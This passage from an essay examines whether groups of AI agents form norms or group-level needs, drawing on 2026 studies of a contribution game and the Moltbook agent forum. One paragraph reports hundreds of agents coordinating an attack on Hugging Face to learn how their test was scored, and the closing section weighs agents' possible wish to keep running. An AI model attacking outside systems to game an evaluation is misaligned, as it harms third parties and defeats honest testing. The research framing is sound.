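This comes close to operational closure, since each agent's opinion helps sustain the others' and depends on them. But the same equation describes a magnet, which stays magnetised after the external field is removed. The population also shows no sign of adaptivity. As support for an opinion falls towards the point of collapse, the pull of the majority weakens, whereas a system protecting itself would respond to the danger.

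### Expecting others to do their share

A norm also requires people to think that they *ought* to behave in a certain way, and matching behaviour can't show this. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) therefore asked agents what they thought. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each had ten tokens per round and could put some into a common fund, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the four. A contributed token thus returned only 0.4 tokens to its giver but 1.6 to the group. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable.

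The agents' answers grew more alike over time, though they agreed less about what was acceptable than about what was typical. Agents that had given less than they thought acceptable tended to give more in the next round. The researchers replaced four of the twelve agents with newcomers that thought half the usual contribution was enough. The difference between the newcomers and the rest almost disappeared within five rounds when the replacement came after 20 rounds, but some of it remained when the replacement came after ten.

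This resembles one of Elder-Vass's norm circles, but the experiment supplied much of the norm. The researchers told agents in the prompt that they could adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group". They also fed each agent's answers about expectations into its next prompt, and this alone raised contributions by between 0.58 and 1.39 tokens, depending on the model. The population's survival didn't depend on the norm, because the game would have continued even if everyone had stopped contributing.

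Stronger enforcement wouldn't settle the matter. *Reading the Room* (2026) points out that groups can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule by enforcing it, including dress codes that have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. AI agents may also be worse than people at passing norms on. *NormGym* (2026) tested how agents pick up an unfamiliar community's norms, and found that they learned from their own violations but not from watching others comply or break the rules. A new baker, by contrast, can learn a bakery's rule by seeing one colleague tell another off for breaking it.

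### Agents on a social network

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents only, opened in January 2026. Its agents discussed their own consciousness and founded a religion called Crustafarianism, and many observers took this as evidence of an emerging AI society. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) argues that people were behind most of the activity that attracted attention. Li reports that security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that people could post as any agent.

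Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were being steered by people. The software behind most of the agents activates them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests somebody is prompting them. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8 per cent irregularly enough to suggest human influence. The rest fell in between. None of the six viral themes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

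These percentages are rough. Timing was unrelated to the other signs of human involvement that Li examined, so the main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li says in one place that the human-influenced agents came back first and in another that the autonomous ones did. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of the forum's network structure, concludes that public data alone can't separate human prompting from the agents' autonomy.

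The agents don't seem to have made Crustafarianism their own. They could have done so even if a person started it, as a bakery can with its founder's concern for cheap bread. But its share of posts fell from 0.51 to 0.18 per cent after the shutdown, and Li attributes the fall to its dependence on human effort.

The evidence about ordinary norms on Moltbook is mixed. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that posts containing risky instructions were more likely to get replies enforcing a norm, and suggests that the agents were beginning to regulate one another. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) finds that agents ignored feedback and didn't adapt to those they interacted with. Both findings could be true if each agent learned in training to warn against risky instructions. The warnings would then come from a habit that many agents had but no group taught or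 maintained.

Agents can organise themselves without being instructed to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that hundreds of OpenAI agents had coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test they were taking was scored. That motive came from the task and gives no reason to think that the group was trying to preserve itself.

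### How to look for a group's own need

To find a need that belongs to the group, researchers would have to make the group's survival depend on something it does, then see whether the group protects that thing. Muralidharan and colleagues' game could be adapted for this by having the common fund also pay for the computing that keeps the population running, so that the population ends if the fund runs out. The agents would see the balance but have no instructions in their prompts to protect it, and their individual scores wouldn't depend on how long the population lasts.

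The researchers could then introduce the same number of low contributors twice, once when the fund is nearly empty and once when it is full. They would mainly measure how much faster contributions recover when the fund is nearly empty, and whether the extra effort stops once the fund is safe. If contributions recovered equally fast both times, the agents might just be following a norm about fair shares. A faster recovery when the fund is nearly empty would suggest that something in the population was responding to the threat to its existence.

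The need could still belong to the agents rather than the group. They may have learned from human writing that one should top up a low fund, or they may want to keep running themselves. The tests suggested for the bakery's rule against frozen dough would help here too. Researchers could guarantee every agent a place in another population, and change the model while keeping the population's records and rules. If the response persisted after both changes, the need would more plausibly belong to the population.
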